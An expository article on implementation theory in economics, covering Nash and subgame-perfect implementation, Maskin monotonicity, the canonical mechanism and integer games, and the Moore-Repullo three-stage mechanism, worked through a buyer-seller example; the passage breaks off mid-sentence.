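# Subgame-perfect and Nash implementation: getting agents to reveal what they know

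## The problem of getting agents to reveal what only they know

Implementation theory is the part of economics and game theory that deals with a designer whose desired outcome depends on facts known only to people with interests of their own. A government that plans a highway does not know what the road is worth to each citizen. An auctioneer who wants to sell a painting to the person who values it most does not know who that is. Since the designer does not know enough to order the right outcome directly, they write rules and hope that people who follow their own interests under those rules will bring it about.

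The field grew out of Leonid Hurwicz's work of 1960 and 1972, which treated economic institutions as systems for exchanging messages. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) recounts that much of the early work left aside the question of when a designer can write rules under which every equilibrium, not just one, leads to a desirable result. It credits Eric Maskin with the first general answer, in 1977.

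The same question arises for AI systems, which often know things about their task, or about the other systems they deal with, that the people who build or deploy them don't. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026), learning AI systems began to participate in mechanisms, and to design them, in 2023.

### States, outcomes and rules

In *Implementation Theory*, Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) set up the problem as follows. A state θ describes the relevant facts, usually the agents' preferences. An outcome is whatever the designer has to settle, such as who gets the painting and at what price, or whether the highway goes ahead and who pays. The designer's goal is a social choice function f, which names one desired outcome f(θ) for each state. Agent i's payoff from outcome a in state θ is u_i(a, θ).

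A mechanism is the set of rules the designer commits to. In its simplest form, it has a list of messages that each agent may send and an outcome function h, which assigns an outcome h(m) to every combination of messages m. It may also have agents speak in turn, each hearing the earlier messages. The goal f depends on the state, but the designer sees only messages, so h can depend only on them. The designer therefore needs an h for which, in every state θ, the messages agents choose to send lead to f(θ).

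Commitment means that the designer announces the rules beforehand and then applies them, even if the messages lead to an outcome the designer would by then prefer to avoid. The designer need not be a separate person. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, points out that two parties to a contract can write the mechanism themselves, so that an outsider, typically a court, only has to enforce it.

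### Nash equilibrium and empty threats

Predicting how agents will behave under a mechanism requires a theory of behaviour. The usual starting point is Nash equilibrium, a profile of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent gains by changing only their own. In a mechanism where all agents send their messages simultaneously, the messages m form a Nash equilibrium in state θ if u_i(h(m), θ) ≥ u_i(h(m′), θ) for every agent i and every m′ that differs from m only in agent i's message. By November 1949, John Nash had defined this equilibrium and proved that every finite game has at least one if players may randomise.

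The definition is too broad for games in which players take turns. The textbook chapter *Subgame Perfection* gives the example of a coffee van whose owner is considering a pitch near a university, where a café has had no competition. If the van stays away, the café earns 5 and the van earns 1. If the van comes, the café can either keep its prices, which gives both of them 2, or slash them, which gives both of them 0.

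In one Nash equilibrium the van comes and the café keeps its prices. In another, the café plans to slash prices if the van comes, and the van stays away. Neither side gains by changing its own strategy in the second equilibrium, because the van would get 0 instead of 1 by coming, and the café never has to carry out its plan. The van's staying away is still an equilibrium outcome if the café would slash prices only with probability q, provided q is at least one half, because the van's expected payoff from coming is then 2(1 − q), which is no more than the 1 it gets by staying away.

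The threat is still empty. Once the van has parked, the café gets 0 if it slashes prices and 2 if it keeps them, so a café that cares about its payoff will keep them. John Harsanyi explains the general problem in the Nobel seminar published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). He says that strategies can satisfy Nash's definition and still include irrational plans. To fix this, Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965 to require equilibrium at every point of the game.

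The simplest way to apply this idea is backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works towards the first. At the last decision the café prefers 2 to 0, so it keeps its prices. The van foresees this and comes, because it gets 2 from coming and 1 from staying away. More generally, a subgame is the part of a game that starts at some decision point and contains everything that can follow, provided that the players know they have reached that point. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies are also in equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The coffee game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the van comes.

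Threats can still work if someone makes them worth carrying out. Suppose the café first deposits 3 with a third party, and loses the deposit if the van comes and the café doesn't slash prices. Keeping prices would then leave the café with 2 − 3 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets from slashing them. The van knows the café would fight, so it stays away, and the café earns 5 and gets its deposit back. The price war and the loss of the deposit are off-path threats, meaning penalties or choices that shape behaviour although equilibrium play never reaches them. An announcement alone would not have worked, because the café needed someone to hold it to its word. A designer who can commit to rules can supply such threats, and the three-stage mechanism of John Moore and Rafael Repullo relies on them.

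### Facts that each agent holds alone

"Private information" has two meanings. In the main case treated here, every agent knows the state and only the designer does not. Economists call this complete information, which means the state is common knowledge among the agents: each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In many other problems, each agent knows only their own part of the state, such as what the highway is worth to them, and has to guess the rest.

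The main tool for these other problems is the revelation principle. It concerns direct mechanisms, in which agents report their own part of the state, known as their type. In any equilibrium of any mechanism, an agent of type t sends some message m(t). A direct mechanism can instead ask the agent for a type and treat a report of t′ exactly as the original mechanism treated m(t′). If an agent of type t gained by reporting t′, the agent would also have gained by sending m(t′) in the original mechanism, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the direct mechanism and gives the same outcomes. This means a designer looking for the best achievable result can search among direct mechanisms alone, which is a far smaller task.

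Strategy-proofness is the strongest version of truthfulness. A social choice function is strategy-proof if, when the designer asks agents for their types and applies the function to the answers, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each agent whatever the others report. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a family of mechanisms with this property in the early 1970s. Suppose a bridge costs 100 and three residents value it at 50, 40 and 30. Each reports a value. If the reports sum to more than 100, the town builds the bridge and each resident pays the cost minus the total of the others' reports. If everyone is truthful, the fees are 30, 20 and 10, which raise only 60, a known weakness of the scheme. A resident's report affects whether the town builds but not the size of their own fee, and an honest report gets the bridge built exactly when it is worth more to that resident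 than the fee.

Even here there is a bad equilibrium. If all three residents report zero, the town does not build the bridge, although it is worth 120 to them in total. A resident who wanted to change that alone would have to report more than 100 and pay 100 for something worth at most 50 to them, so nobody gains by deviating. We can reasonably discount this equilibrium, because reporting zero never does better than reporting the truth and sometimes does worse. The larger problem is that few goals are strategy-proof. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if at least three outcomes are possible and agents may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rule is dictatorship, under which one fixed agent always gets their favourite.

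Designers therefore often require only that honesty be best on average when the others are honest too. The other equilibria are then much harder to dismiss. In a double auction, a seller names an asking price, a buyer names a bid, and they trade at a price in between if the bid is higher. When both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, in one equilibrium they trade whenever the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. No mechanism that people join voluntarily can achieve greater expected gains from trade. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, citing work by Leininger, Linhart and Radner, notes that the same auction has infinitely many other equilibria, with expected gains ranging from this upper limit down to zero. The revelation principle doesn't solve this problem, because it reproduces one equilibrium without ruling out others in either the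 original mechanism or the new one.

### Full and partial implementation

A mechanism partially implements a social choice function if, in every state, at least one equilibrium gives the desired outcome. It fully implements the function if, in every state, an equilibrium exists and every equilibrium gives the desired outcome. Some authors also use the term weak implementation, which differs from full implementation only when the designer's goal allows several acceptable outcomes in a state. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) splits full implementation into two requirements, that a good equilibrium exists and that no bad ones do. The split is useful because a mechanism can fail either requirement.

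Under complete information, partial implementation is nearly trivial. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a mechanism for three or more agents in which the designer asks each agent to report the whole state, applies f to the report they agree on, and ignores a single dissenter. If the others tell the truth, no agent can change the outcome by lying, so honesty is an equilibrium. This works for any goal, including one that every agent dislikes.

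If all the agents report the same false state, no single agent can change the outcome, so the lie is also an equilibrium. Agents who would all do better under the lie have an obvious reason to settle on it. We therefore learn little about complete-information problems from the existence of a truthful equilibrium, and most of the literature on them takes full implementation as the standard.

### A buyer, a seller and a court

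In many contracts, several parties know a fact that the designer cannot learn. In Serrano's example of a house renovation, the owner and the contractor both know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, but neither can prove it to a judge. Such facts are observable but not verifiable, meaning that the parties see them but a court cannot establish them. A court cannot enforce a contract that makes payment depend directly on such a fact. The parties can instead use a mechanism, a contract that makes payment depend on what they later say about the fact, which a court can enforce if it can verify what they said.

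The running example comes from Oliver Hart and John Moore, in the version that Aghion and colleagues use. A seller can supply one unit of a good at no cost. The good is worth θ to the buyer, where θ is 14 if the quality is high and 10 if it is low. If they trade at price p, the buyer's payoff is θ − p and the seller's is p. Both know the quality, but a court does not. The goal is for them to always trade at a price equal to the true value, 14 or 10.

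A price that depends on quality matters most when the seller can influence quality beforehand. A seller who spends 3 to raise quality from low to high gains 1 overall if the price rises from 10 to 14, but loses 3 if it stays at 10.

Asking only the buyer does not reveal the good's quality. Suppose the price is 14 if the buyer says "high" and 10 if the buyer says "low". With a high-quality good, the buyer gets 14 − 14 = 0 by telling the truth and 14 − 10 = 4 by lying. With a low-quality good, the buyer gets 10 − 10 = 0 by telling the truth and 10 − 14 = −4 by lying. The buyer therefore always says "low" and pays 10. Asking the buyer different questions would not help, because if the answers alone set the price, a buyer with a high-quality good could give the answers that lead to a price of 10. Asking only the seller also fails, because the seller would always say "high" to get 14.

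The remaining option is to use the two parties to check each other. Suppose both report the quality at the same time. If the reports agree, they trade at the price set for that quality. Otherwise, they do not trade.

| Reports | Payoffs if quality is high | Payoffs if quality is low |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "high": trade at 14 | buyer 0, seller 14 | buyer −4, seller 14 |
| Both say "low": trade at 10 | buyer 4, seller 10 | buyer 0, seller 10 |
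| Reports differ: no trade | buyer 0, seller 0 | buyer 0, seller 0 |

Honesty is now a Nash equilibrium in both states, so the mechanism partially implements the goal, but it does not fully implement it. When the quality is high, it is also an equilibrium for both to report "low", because a seller who contradicts the buyer gets nothing instead of selling at 10. The buyer prefers this equilibrium to the honest one, in which the buyer gets 0 whether or not the two reports match.

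Fines for disagreement do not fix this. A fine of 1 on each party gives the buyer a reason to match an honest seller, but it also gives the seller another reason to match a dishonest buyer. A fine of 5 is worse because it also creates a false equilibrium when the quality is low, where a buyer facing a seller who says "high" would accept a loss of 4 to avoid the fine. No other scheme of simultaneous reports and payments would achieve full implementation in Nash equilibrium, because the goal violates Maskin monotonicity, a condition on how the desired outcome may change when the agents' rankings change.

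## Nash implementation and Maskin monotonicity

Maskin monotonicity is a condition on the goal alone, so a designer can check it before writing any rules. Suppose the goal f picks outcome a in state θ, and the state changes to θ′. If no agent prefers any outcome to a in θ′ that they did not already prefer to a in θ, a monotonic goal still picks a.

More precisely, let L_i(a, θ) be the set of outcomes that agent i likes no better than a in state θ. The goal f satisfies Maskin monotonicity if, for every pair of states θ and θ′:

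if L_i(f(θ), θ) ⊆ L_i(f(θ), θ′) for every agent i, then f(θ′) = f(θ).

Maskin monotonicity depends on how a compares with each other alternative rather than on its position in the ranking. Suppose an agent ranks b first, a second and c third. If the ranking changes to c, a, b, then a is still second but has fallen below c. If it changes to a, b, c, then a has risen above b and is still above c.

The condition is easier to use when turned around. If f(θ) and f(θ′) differ, there must be an agent i and an outcome b such that

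u_i(f(θ), θ) ≥ u_i(b, θ) and u_i(b, θ′) > u_i(f(θ), θ′).

*Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) calls agent i a whistle-blower and b a test allocation or, more generally, a test outcome. The designer can offer b to agent i whenever everyone reports θ. The agent gains by taking b if the report is false and the true state is θ′, but has no reason to take it if the report is true. Taking b therefore shows that the others are lying, and the whistle-blower needs no other proof.

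### Why every implementable goal is monotonic

*Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin, 1999) shows that a goal must be monotonic if some mechanism fully implements it in Nash equilibrium. Maskin first circulated this result in 1977. The proof uses little more than the definition of equilibrium.

1. Suppose a mechanism with outcome function h fully implements f. In state θ it then has an equilibrium m with h(m) = f(θ).
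2. Hold the other agents' messages fixed, and let O_i be the set of outcomes that agent i can bring about by changing their own message. Since m is an equilibrium in state θ, agent i likes nothing in O_i better than f(θ). In symbols, O_i ⊆ L_i(f(θ), θ).
3. Now let the state change to θ′, and suppose f(θ) falls in no agent's ranking, so that L_i(f(θ), θ) ⊆ L_i(f(θ), θ′) for every i. Then O_i ⊆ L_i(f(θ), θ′), which means that no agent gains by deviating from m in state θ′ either.
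4. So m is also an equilibrium in state θ′, and it still gives f(θ). Full implementation requires every equilibrium in state θ′ to give f(θ′). Therefore f(θ′) = f(θ).

The third step works because O_i depends on the rules and on the other agents' messages, but not on the state, which the designer cannot see.

The argument holds for any number of agents, messages of any length and fines of any size. It also covers mechanisms in which agents take turns, if we treat each agent's complete plan of action as a single message. Taking turns can help only if we adopt a stricter theory of behaviour that rules out some Nash equilibria.

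### Why the price goal fails

To show that the goal in the running example is not monotonic, we have to consider every outcome the designer could offer as a test, including lotteries and fines. Aghion and colleagues write an outcome as (q, y_B, y_S), where q is the probability of trade and y_B and y_S are the amounts of money the buyer and seller receive, with a negative amount meaning a payment. The two amounts cannot add up to more than zero, but they can add up to less if someone pays a fine to a third party. The buyer's payoff is θq + y_B and the seller's is y_S. The goal is trade at a price of 10 when quality is low, which is (1, −10, 10), and at 14 when it is high, which is (1, −14, 14).

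Suppose quality is high and both parties report that it is low. The seller cannot be the whistle-blower, because the seller cares only about y_S and ranks all outcomes the same way in both states. That leaves the buyer. A test outcome for the buyer would have to satisfy two conditions:

- If quality is low, the buyer must not prefer it to buying at 10: 10q + y_B ≤ 10 − 10 = 0.
- If quality is high, the buyer must prefer it to buying at 10: 14q + y_B > 14 − 10 = 4.

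The first condition gives y_B ≤ −10q, so 14q + y_B is at most 4q. The second condition then requires 4q > 4, or q > 1. Since q is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so no test outcome exists and the goal is not monotonic.

The two states differ in that the buyer values the good more when quality is high. To exploit that difference, the designer would have to offer the buyer more of the good for more money, but the buyer is already certain to get all of it.

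The opposite lie, in which both parties report "high" when quality is low, is easy to catch. Not trading is a test outcome because it gives the buyer 0 instead of −4 when quality is low, while the buyer gets 0 either way when quality is high. This is why the simultaneous mechanism in the previous section had a false equilibrium only when quality was high.

The exact prices do not matter. If the price for a low-quality good is p instead of 10, the conditions become 10q + y_B ≤ 10 − p and 14q + y_B > 14 − p, and subtracting the first from the second again gives q > 1. Any goal that requires trade with certainty at a price that varies with quality therefore fails. Splitting the surplus equally, at prices of 7 and 5, is one such goal. Trading at a fixed price satisfies monotonicity trivially, because the desired outcome never changes. The obstacle in this example is therefore dividing the surplus,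 not ensuring trade. According to Aghion and colleagues, the goals that contract theorists usually study fail in the same way.

The situation changes if the designer can tolerate a small chance of no trade. Suppose the goal for a low-quality good is trade with probability 0.99 for a payment of 9.90. Certain trade at 10 is now a test outcome. If quality is low, it gives the buyer 0, as the goal does. If quality is high, it gives the buyer 4, while the goal gives 0.99 × 14 − 9.90 = 3.96. The gain is only 0.04, but monotonicity does not require a large gain. This helps explain why, as Serrano points out, monotonicity becomes a very weak condition when the designer may use lotteries and settle for an approximation.

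### A committee goal that passes

The following example adapts one from Palfrey's survey *Implementation Theory* (1995). Three committee members must choose between a library, a park and a pool. They know each other's rankings, but the official who will carry out the decision knows only that one of two states holds.

| Member | Ranking in state 1 | Ranking in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | library, park, pool | library, park, pool |
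| Ben | park, pool, library | park, pool, library |
| Carla | pool, library, park | library, pool, park |

The official wants to build whichever option would beat each of the others in a majority vote, and to build the pool if there is no such option. In state 2 the library beats both alternatives, because Ana and Carla rank it first. In state 1 the library beats the park, the park beats the pool and the pool beats the library, so no option beats both of the others. The goal is therefore the pool in state 1 and the library in state 2.

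This goal is monotonic, with Carla as the whistle-blower. If the committee falsely reports state 1, the official plans to build the pool. Carla prefers the library to the pool, but would not if the report were true, so the library is a test outcome. If the committee falsely reports state 2, the pool is a test outcome for the same reason.

Now suppose the official falls back on the park instead of the pool. The goal is then the park in state 1 and the library in state 2. This goal, which is Palfrey's original example, is not monotonic. Carla ranks the park last in both states, so it cannot fall in her ranking, and nobody else's ranking changes. So any equilibrium that leads to the park in state 1 would also be an equilibrium in state 2. Both versions of the goal follow the majority when there is one and differ only in the fallback.

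### When monotonicity is enough

Maskin also gave a partial converse. With three or more agents, if a goal is monotonic and satisfies a condition called no veto power, some mechanism fully implements it. Maskin and Sjostrom recount that his 1977 paper lacked a complete proof, and that other economists supplied one between 1986 and 1988.

No veto power requires the goal to pick any outcome that all agents, or all but one, rank first. The committee's goal satisfies this condition. In state 1 the members have three different favourites, so the condition does not apply, and in state 2 the goal picks the library, which two of the three rank first. When agents are dividing goods or money among themselves, the condition usually holds automatically, because each agent's favourite outcome is to get everything.

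The proof constructs a single mechanism that works for every such goal, known as the canonical mechanism. In a version simplified for goals that name one outcome per state, each agent submits a state, a wish (any outcome they like) and a whole number, which can be 0 or as large as they please. The designer then applies three rules:

- **Unanimity.** If all agents report the same state θ with the number 0, the designer carries out f(θ).
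- **Lone dissenter.** If all agents but one report the same state θ with the number 0, the designer checks how the dissenter would rank outcomes in state θ. If the dissenter would like their wish no better than f(θ) in that state, the designer grants it. Otherwise the designer carries out f(θ).
- **Integer game.** In all other cases, the agent who submitted the highest number gets their wish. A fixed order of agents settles ties.

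Suppose the true state is 1 and all three committee members report it with the number 0, so the official builds the pool. If Ben dissents and wishes for the park, the official refuses, because Ben would prefer the park to the pool even in state 1. Ana cannot get the library for the same reason, and Carla already has her favourite. Since no one can gain by deviating, honest reporting is an equilibrium.

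Now suppose the true state is 2 and all three report state 1. Ana and Carla would both prefer the library to the pool. If Ana asked for the library, the official would refuse, because she would also prefer it in state 1. The official would grant Carla's request, because in state 1 she would prefer the pool. Carla therefore gains by dissenting, so the false report is not an equilibrium.

The check on the dissenter's wish has to be exactly this strict. If the designer granted every wish, Ben would break up the honest equilibrium in state 1. But the designer has to grant some wishes, because otherwise the agents could agree on any lie, as in the simple mechanism. Monotonicity guarantees that whenever the agents agree on a lie that would change the outcome, at least one of them has a wish that passes the check.

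The integer game applies when two or more agents dissent. Any agent who is not getting their favourite outcome can name a higher number and get it. If the designer instead carried out a fixed outcome in these cases, four agents could all report different states, and none could restore near-unanimity alone. The fixed outcome would then be an equilibrium outcome whether or not it was the right one.

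This leaves two ways in which agents could disagree in equilibrium. If they are playing the integer game, all of them must be getting their favourite outcome. If only one agent dissents, each of the others could start an integer game by naming a high number, so all of the others must be getting their favourite. In both cases at least n − 1 of the n agents rank the outcome first, and the no-veto-power condition ensures that it is the right one. In the committee's state 2, for example, Ben can keep dissenting in equilibrium only if the official builds the library.

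A rule can be implemented without satisfying no veto power. Maskin and Sjostrom's example is the rule that accepts every outcome that all agents like at least as much as the status quo. Any single agent can veto a change under this rule, yet a designer can fully implement it when there are three or more agents. Moore and Repullo (1990), in *Nash Implementation*, gave a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. It rules out what Maskin and Sjostrom call awkward outcomes. The designer could give a lone dissenter such an outcome in one state without rewarding the dissent, but it would become a wrong equilibrium in another state because everyone else ranks it first.

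### Why two agents are harder

With two agents, the designer cannot tell who the dissenter is. If the buyer reports low quality and the seller reports high quality, either of them could be lying. The designer must choose a single outcome for these reports that gives neither agent a reason to cause the disagreement.

Let agent 1 send the message that belongs to the honest equilibrium in state θ, and agent 2 the one that belongs to the honest equilibrium in state θ′. The outcome b that follows must satisfy

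u_1(f(θ′), θ′) ≥ u_1(b, θ′) and u_2(f(θ), θ) ≥ u_2(b, θ).

The first inequality keeps agent 1 honest when the true state is θ′, and the second keeps agent 2 honest when it is θ. In the running example, forbidding trade satisfies both, which is why honesty was an equilibrium when both parties reported the quality. The problem with the 14/10 goal therefore comes from monotonicity, not from having only two agents.

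Without such a punishment, a designer can implement much less. Hurwicz and David Schmeidler showed in 1978, as did Maskin, that if two agents may have any strict ranking of the outcomes, the only efficient goals a designer can fully implement in Nash equilibrium are dictatorial. A goal is efficient here if it never picks an outcome when both agents would prefer another.

Maskin and Sjostrom give a short proof. For any outcome a, one of the agents must be able to bring about a whatever the other does. If neither could, each agent would have a message that stops the other from reaching a. Suppose they both send these messages and the result is x. In a state where both rank a first and x second, neither can gain by changing only their own message, so x is an equilibrium outcome even though both prefer a, which contradicts efficiency. Now suppose agent 1 can always bring about a and agent 2 can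 always bring about some other outcome b. In a state where agent 1 ranks a first and agent 2 ranks b first, no equilibrium exists, because at least one of them would always want to deviate. So the same agent must be able to bring about every outcome, which makes that agent a dictator.

This result does not apply to many economic problems, because the possible preferences are more limited. If two people are dividing goods and both always want more, the designer can threaten to leave them both with nothing when they disagree. Maskin and Sjostrom show that this threat lets the designer implement, without an integer game, any monotonic goal that always gives both people something. Moore and Repullo, who also found the exact condition for two agents, treat the two-agent case as the most important one for contracts and bargaining.

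### The objection to integer games

The canonical mechanism uses an integer game to rule out disagreement. Suppose the committee is in state 1, where the three members have different favourites, and they end up in this game. Whoever is losing would want to name a higher number, and so would the next loser, without end. The game therefore has no equilibrium, which makes it harmless in the proof, but we still don't know what Ana, Ben and Carla would actually do.

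Matthew Jackson and John Moore both raised this objection in 1992. To see it more clearly, suppose the official caps the numbers at 100 and breaks ties in Ana's favour. If all three members name 100 and wish for their own favourites, Ana wins and the official builds the library. Neither Ben nor Carla can name a higher number or restore unanimity alone, so this is an equilibrium, and it gives the wrong outcome for state 1. Without the cap, the mechanism excludes it only because there is no highest number.

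Artemov (2020), in *Integer Game with Delay*, describes a more damaging version of the problem, which he credits to Jackson. Suppose Ben thinks that Ana might name any number, however large. Whatever number Ben considers, a higher one would give him a better chance of winning, so he has no best reply. Nash equilibrium assumes that agents give best replies, so it is a poor guide to a game in which best replies may not exist. Ben's belief is also hard to dismiss, because a player of this game should worry that an opponent will name an enormous number.

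Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, assumed only that agents avoid dominated strategies, meaning those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Under this assumption, a designer who can use an integer game, rewarding the agent who names the highest number, can achieve almost any goal, while a designer without such devices can implement only strategy-proof social choice functions. This result does not carry over directly to Nash equilibrium, but it is a good reason to ask what a mechanism could achieve there without its integer game.

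One alternative is a modulo game, which needs only a few numbers. Each of the three members names 1, 2 or 3. The official adds up the numbers, divides by 3 and uses the remainder to pick whose wish to grant. A member who knows the other two numbers can always choose one that wins. So if the members have different favourites, no equilibrium exists in which each picks a definite number.

However, the modulo game also has an equilibrium in which each member names 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Each then wins one time in three, and nobody can improve their chances by choosing differently. Suppose the official replaces the integer game with the modulo game, which always has best replies, and all three members pick numbers at random and name their favourites as their wishes. In state 1 the official then builds the pool, the right outcome, only one time in three, so the change brings back bad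 equilibria.

Maskin and Sjostrom explain that random play can cause trouble in the integer version too. An agent who doesn't know whether the others will agree has to submit the same wish for two cases, one where it must pass the check on a lone dissenter and one where it should be the agent's favourite in an integer game. Maskin fixes this by letting agents submit a separate wish for each consensus that the others might reach, so they lose nothing by also naming a very high number. This removes the bad random equilibria, but it relies on numbers without an upper limit, which Jackson objected to.

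Artemov's own solution is to deter high numbers by making everyone wait for the outcome for as long as the winner's number specifies. Since agents dislike delay, an extremely high number is no longer worth naming, and each agent has a best reply whatever the others do. The game still has no equilibrium, because whoever names the lowest number never wins and would do better to name a higher one. So the mechanism still discourages disagreement, but we can't predict what agents would do if they ended up in that game.

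This objection affects only the claim that monotonicity is enough, not the proof that it is necessary. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux note that general proofs that it is enough had relied on integer games or similar devices. Palfrey replies that these mechanisms exist to prove theorems, and that a designer with a specific goal can usually find something simpler. His reply is fair for problems such as dividing goods between two people, and economists have since found finite mechanisms that avoid integer games much more generally. The objection seems to me correct for the canonical mechanism itself.

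### Familiar goals that are not monotonic

Under a monotonic goal, the desired outcome must stay the same if the state changes but every agent still ranks the outcomes the same way. A goal that also depends on how strongly agents feel is therefore not monotonic. For example, a utilitarian who wants to maximise total happiness may want a different outcome when one agent's preference becomes much more intense, even if no ranking changes.

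Some common voting rules also violate monotonicity. Suppose seven people vote by plurality, where the option with the most first places wins. Three rank a first, two rank b first, and two rank c first, b second and a last. Option a wins with three votes. If the last two voters then move b above c, option b wins with four, even though a is still last for those two voters and has not fallen in anyone's ranking. Maskin and Sjostrom report that the Borda count, which awards points by rank, and the Copeland rule, which counts pairwise victories, are not monotonic either. With three or more options, no mechanism implements any of these three rules in Nash equilibrium, even weakly.

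This problem is hard to avoid in elections. If voters may have any strict ranking, a monotonic social choice function must be strategy-proof. Suppose instead that Ana can change the outcome from a to b, which she prefers, by misreporting her ranking. Consider a state in which she ranks b first and a second, while everyone else's ranking is unchanged. Compared with her true ranking, a has not fallen, so the function must choose a. Compared with her false ranking, b has not fallen, so the function must also choose b, which is impossible because it can choose only one outcome. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategy-proof function with three or more possible outcomes is dictatorial, so a monotonic one must be too. On such domains, as Novikov observes, moving from dominant strategies to Nash equilibrium does not make it possible to implement any more goals that specify a single outcome.

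A designer can avoid this problem in three ways. There may be only two options, in which case majority rule is monotonic, because the winning option still wins if nobody switches to the other. The goal may accept several outcomes in each state, such as every outcome that the agents would not unanimously give up for another. Or the designer may know enough to rule out most rankings, as the official did with the committee.

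In markets, the usual goal is the Walrasian rule, which picks the allocations that perfect competition would produce. In these allocations, each person gets the bundle they like best among those they can afford at the going prices, and supply equals demand. The rule is monotonic if everyone ends up with some of every good and preferences are smooth. If preferences then change so that an allocation is no longer competitive, someone must want to trade a little more at the old prices, and the result of that trade is a test outcome.

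The argument can fail if someone ends up with none of a good. Bochet (2003), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation and the Walrasian Correspondence*, gives an example with two traders who each start with two units of each of two goods. At prices of 2 and 1, the first trader ends up with one unit of the first good and all four units of the second, and the other trader gets the remaining three units of the first good. In one state, the first trader has little use for more than four units of the second good and is content with this bundle. In the other state, the first trader would like a fifth unit at that price, so the allocation is no longer competitive. The two states differ only in how the first trader ranks bundles that the economy cannot supply, so the designer has no test outcome to offer, just as the designer in the running example could not offer a probability of trade above one.

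Rules for compromise between two people can also fail. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, propose giving each policy a score for each person. The score is the share of all policies that the person likes no better than that one. The compromise is the policy whose lower score is highest. Suppose two officials must choose a number between 0 and 1. One wants it as low as possible and the other as high as possible, so the compromise is 0.5, which scores 0.5 for each of them.

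Now suppose the second official instead wants the number to be as close as possible to 0.6. This official still prefers 0.5 to every lower number, so 0.5 has not fallen in either ranking. But the compromise moves to 0.4, which scores 0.6 for both. The rule is therefore not monotonic, so no mechanism can fully implement it in Nash equilibrium. Echenique and Núñez fully implement the compromise in subgame-perfect equilibrium by having the two people make proposals in turn.

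## Subgame-perfect implementation and the Moore-Repullo mechanism

No mechanism fully implements the 14/10 price goal in Nash equilibrium, but a three-stage mechanism does so in subgame-perfect equilibrium. The design is due to Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, and Aghion and colleagues give a version for these prices:

1. The buyer says that quality is high or low. If the buyer says "high", they trade at 14 and the game ends.
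2. If the buyer says "low", the seller can let this pass or challenge it. If the seller lets it pass, they trade at 10 and the game ends.
3. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and can then buy the good for 6. If the buyer does so, the seller receives the 6 and also the fine of 9. If the buyer refuses, the seller pays the third party 9 as well, and a coin flip decides who gets the good.

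| How the game ends | Payoffs if quality is high | Payoffs if quality is low |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer says "high" | buyer 0, seller 14 | buyer −4, seller 14 |
| Buyer says "low", no challenge | buyer 4, seller 10 | buyer 0, seller 10 |
| Challenge, buyer buys at 6 | buyer −1, seller 15 | buyer −5, seller 15 |
| Challenge, buyer refuses | buyer −2, seller −2 | buyer −4, seller −4 |

Backward induction starts at the third stage. If quality is high, a challenged buyer gets 14 − 6 − 9 = −1 by buying and 7 − 9 = −2 by refusing, so the buyer buys. The seller therefore gets 15 by challenging a report of "low" and 10 by accepting it, so the seller challenges. The buyer foresees this and truthfully says "high", which yields 0 rather than −1, and they trade at 14.

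If quality is low, a challenged buyer gets 10 − 6 − 9 = −5 by buying and 5 − 9 = −4 by refusing, so the buyer refuses. The seller would therefore get −4 by challenging, but gets 10 by letting the report pass. This means the buyer can safely report "low", which gives 0 instead of −4, and they trade at 10. Each state has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which nobody pays a fine.

Aghion and colleagues get the seller's −2 and −4 by crediting the seller with half the good's value after a refusal. Since the seller has no use for the good in this example, −9 would be more consistent. The conclusion is the same either way, because all three numbers are far below 10.

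The price of 6 ensures that the buyer buys only if quality is high. The buyer has already paid the fine of 9 when deciding whether to buy, so the choice is between the whole good for 6 and half a chance of it for nothing. The other half chance is worth 7 if quality is high and 5 if it is low, so any price between 5 and 7 would have the same effect. The fine deters the buyer from lying about quality. With a fine of F, a buyer who lies about a high-quality good ends up with 14 − 6 − F, which is less than 0 only if F is more than 8.

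### The bad Nash equilibrium

Suppose quality is high, the buyer always says "low" and would refuse the offer after a challenge, and the seller never challenges. They trade at 10, which is the wrong price. The buyer gets 4 and would get 0 by saying "high". The seller gets 10 and would get −2 by challenging, because the buyer would refuse. Neither gains by changing only their own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

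Maskin's proof implies that, because the goal is not monotonic, any mechanism with an honest Nash equilibrium for low quality also has a false one for high quality, however many stages the mechanism has. In the false equilibrium, the two parties use the same strategies that they follow honestly when quality is low.

Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium because the buyer's threat to refuse is not credible. After a challenge, a buyer with a high-quality good gets −2 by refusing and −1 by buying. But this choice changes the buyer's payoff by only 1, while it changes the seller's by 17. A challenge raises the seller's payoff from 10 to 15 if the buyer buys and lowers it to −2 if the buyer refuses, so it is worthwhile only if the seller thinks the buyer will buy with probability of at least 12/17, or about 71%. If the seller's payoff after a refusal is instead counted as −9, the figure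 rises to 79%.

### The general three-stage form

Moore and Repullo's general version for two agents uses money in the same way. Agent 1's payoff is u_1(d, θ_1) − t_1 and agent 2's is u_2(d, θ_2) + t_2, where d is a decision, such as whether to build a bridge, t_1 is what agent 1 pays and t_2 is what agent 2 receives. Both agents know θ_1 and θ_2. The first phase reveals θ_1:

1. Agent 1 announces θ_1.
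2. Agent 2 either agrees, which starts the second phase, or challenges by naming a different φ_1.
3. After a challenge, agent 1 pays a fine Δ and chooses between decision x at price t_x and decision y at price t_y. The game then ends.

The designer chooses this test pair so that

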